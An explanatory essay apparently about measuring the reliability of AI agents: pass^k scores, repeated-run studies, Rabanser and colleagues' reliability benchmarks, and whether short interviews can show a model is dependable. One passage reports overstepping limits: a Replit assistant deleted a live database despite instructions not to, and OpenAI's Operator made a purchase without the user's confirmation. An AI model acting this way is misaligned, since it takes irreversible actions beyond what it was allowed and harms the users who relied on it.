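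Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success at every task has a pass^8 of about 17 per cent (0.8^8), while one that always completes the same 80 per cent of the tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 80 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks in single attempts, and its pass^8 on the retail company's tasks was below 25 per cent.

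A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it is bad at the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing the repeated-trial score by the success rate in single attempts. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of single attempts and has a pass^3 of 60 per cent scores 0.75, meaning that its success rate falls by a quarter when it has to succeed three times in a row.

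METR's repeated runs suggest that many failures recur when a model attempts the same task again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. It also cites an estimate that the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in all of four runs is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 per cent horizon.

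The second figure would be larger if a model were equally likely to fail at every task of the same length. It would then need an 84 per cent chance of success in each run to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. The 80 per cent horizon is usually more than four times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, and the 84 per cent horizon would be shorter still. Models evidently tend to fail at the same tasks each time. Asking nine copies of a model the same question therefore provides much less evidence than asking nine different questions.

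The same fact casts doubt on the idea that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve, because the agent fails early at many of the hard tasks and the tasks still going later are mostly easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao used repeated runs to look for a falling rate within tasks and found none in the main analyses. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises at least some of the time, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. These conclusions depend on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

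### Has reliability kept up with ability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

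Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable by the researchers' overall score. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

Many of the models had more trouble with reworded requests than with tool failures. Most coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The latest models generally handled rewording a little better. An interrogator who asks each question once would miss this sensitivity to wording.

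Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than earlier ones, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. A user who checks only an agent's low-confidence answers would therefore miss many mistakes. Serious rule violations in the customer service tasks were rare, and the newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

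The consistency measure makes progress look slower than it would to users. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become more useful. The overall score also depends on how the researchers combined their measures, and the two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Even so, a company that wants to leave an agent unattended has good reason to care whether it fails one run in five.

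Rabanser and colleagues give examples of agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in public use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Safety-critical industries set much stricter limits. The American aviation regulator's target, for example, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that rate by testing alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without such an error, or 1.5 billion two-hour interviews.

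### People also get jobs after short interviews

A defender of the long test could call this standard unreasonable, since employers hire people after an hour or two of conversation, rather than 3,000 interviews, and trust them with patients, money and children.

Employers rarely rely on an interview alone. A nurse also has a qualification, references and years of supervised practice, and usually starts with a probation period. A model can have a track record too, and after a month of public use it may be far longer than any nurse's. That record is then the evidence of reliability, and the interview adds little to it. The record becomes less informative when the developer changes the model, because an update can introduce new faults.

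An interviewer also knows a lot about which human abilities go together. Somebody who can explain how two drugs interact can almost certainly read the label on a bottle. Such inferences are riskier with a machine, whose abilities can be very uneven. OpenAI's agents usually managed alone when monitoring a training run, but did so in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for the software that serves its models to users. An interviewer impressed by their monitoring could easily be wrong about whether they can write this code without help.

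A careless nurse can lose her licence. A model has nothing to lose, but the company that sells or uses it does, so liability is a smaller difference between the two than it may seem. A tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies remain liable for information their chatbots give, according to an American Bar Association article that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Liability gives a company a reason to test its product and can compensate people it harms, but no one can tell from it how often the product will fail.

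The biggest difference is how many people one bad decision can affect. A nurse who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, and makes a serious mistake with 1 per cent of them will harm 50 people in a year. A model that fails at the same rate over a million sessions a day will harm 10,000 people in a day. Human errors can also be correlated, since a faulty textbook can mislead a whole class of nurses. But those nurses work in different hospitals, alongside colleagues who learned from other books, so somebody may notice the error.

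The comparison with hiring works best when the machine, like a new employee, has limited duties and a supervisor who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody reviews its output. They recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision.

### What a skilled questioner can find

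Interviews are much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. Suppose a fault appears in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, but an expert who knows where models go wrong can bring it out in one interview in five. The expert would have an 87 per cent chance of finding it in nine interviews. Someone watching ordinary use would need about 20,000 conversations to have the same chance.

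When an expert finds a fault in an interview, her success rate does not show how often the fault will affect the public, because she was looking for it. A developer can estimate how often it will by searching records of real use for the same kind of request. If the expert finds no faults, she has some evidence that the machine lacks the ones she looked for, but little evidence about others.

Shared faults are an advantage at this stage. An interviewer who discovers that one nurse confuses two drugs learns very little about other nurses. If she discovers the same fault in a model, she learns something about every copy, and the developer can correct them all together. The interviewer should then repeat her questions, since the correction may have failed or caused a new problem.

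The machine's nine interviews under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules take 18 hours, enough for 216 five-minute conversations. An organiser who wanted to find such faults could instead use that time to have experts ask roughly 40 questions in five wordings each, with a new conversation for each wording, and check whether the answers were correct and consistent.
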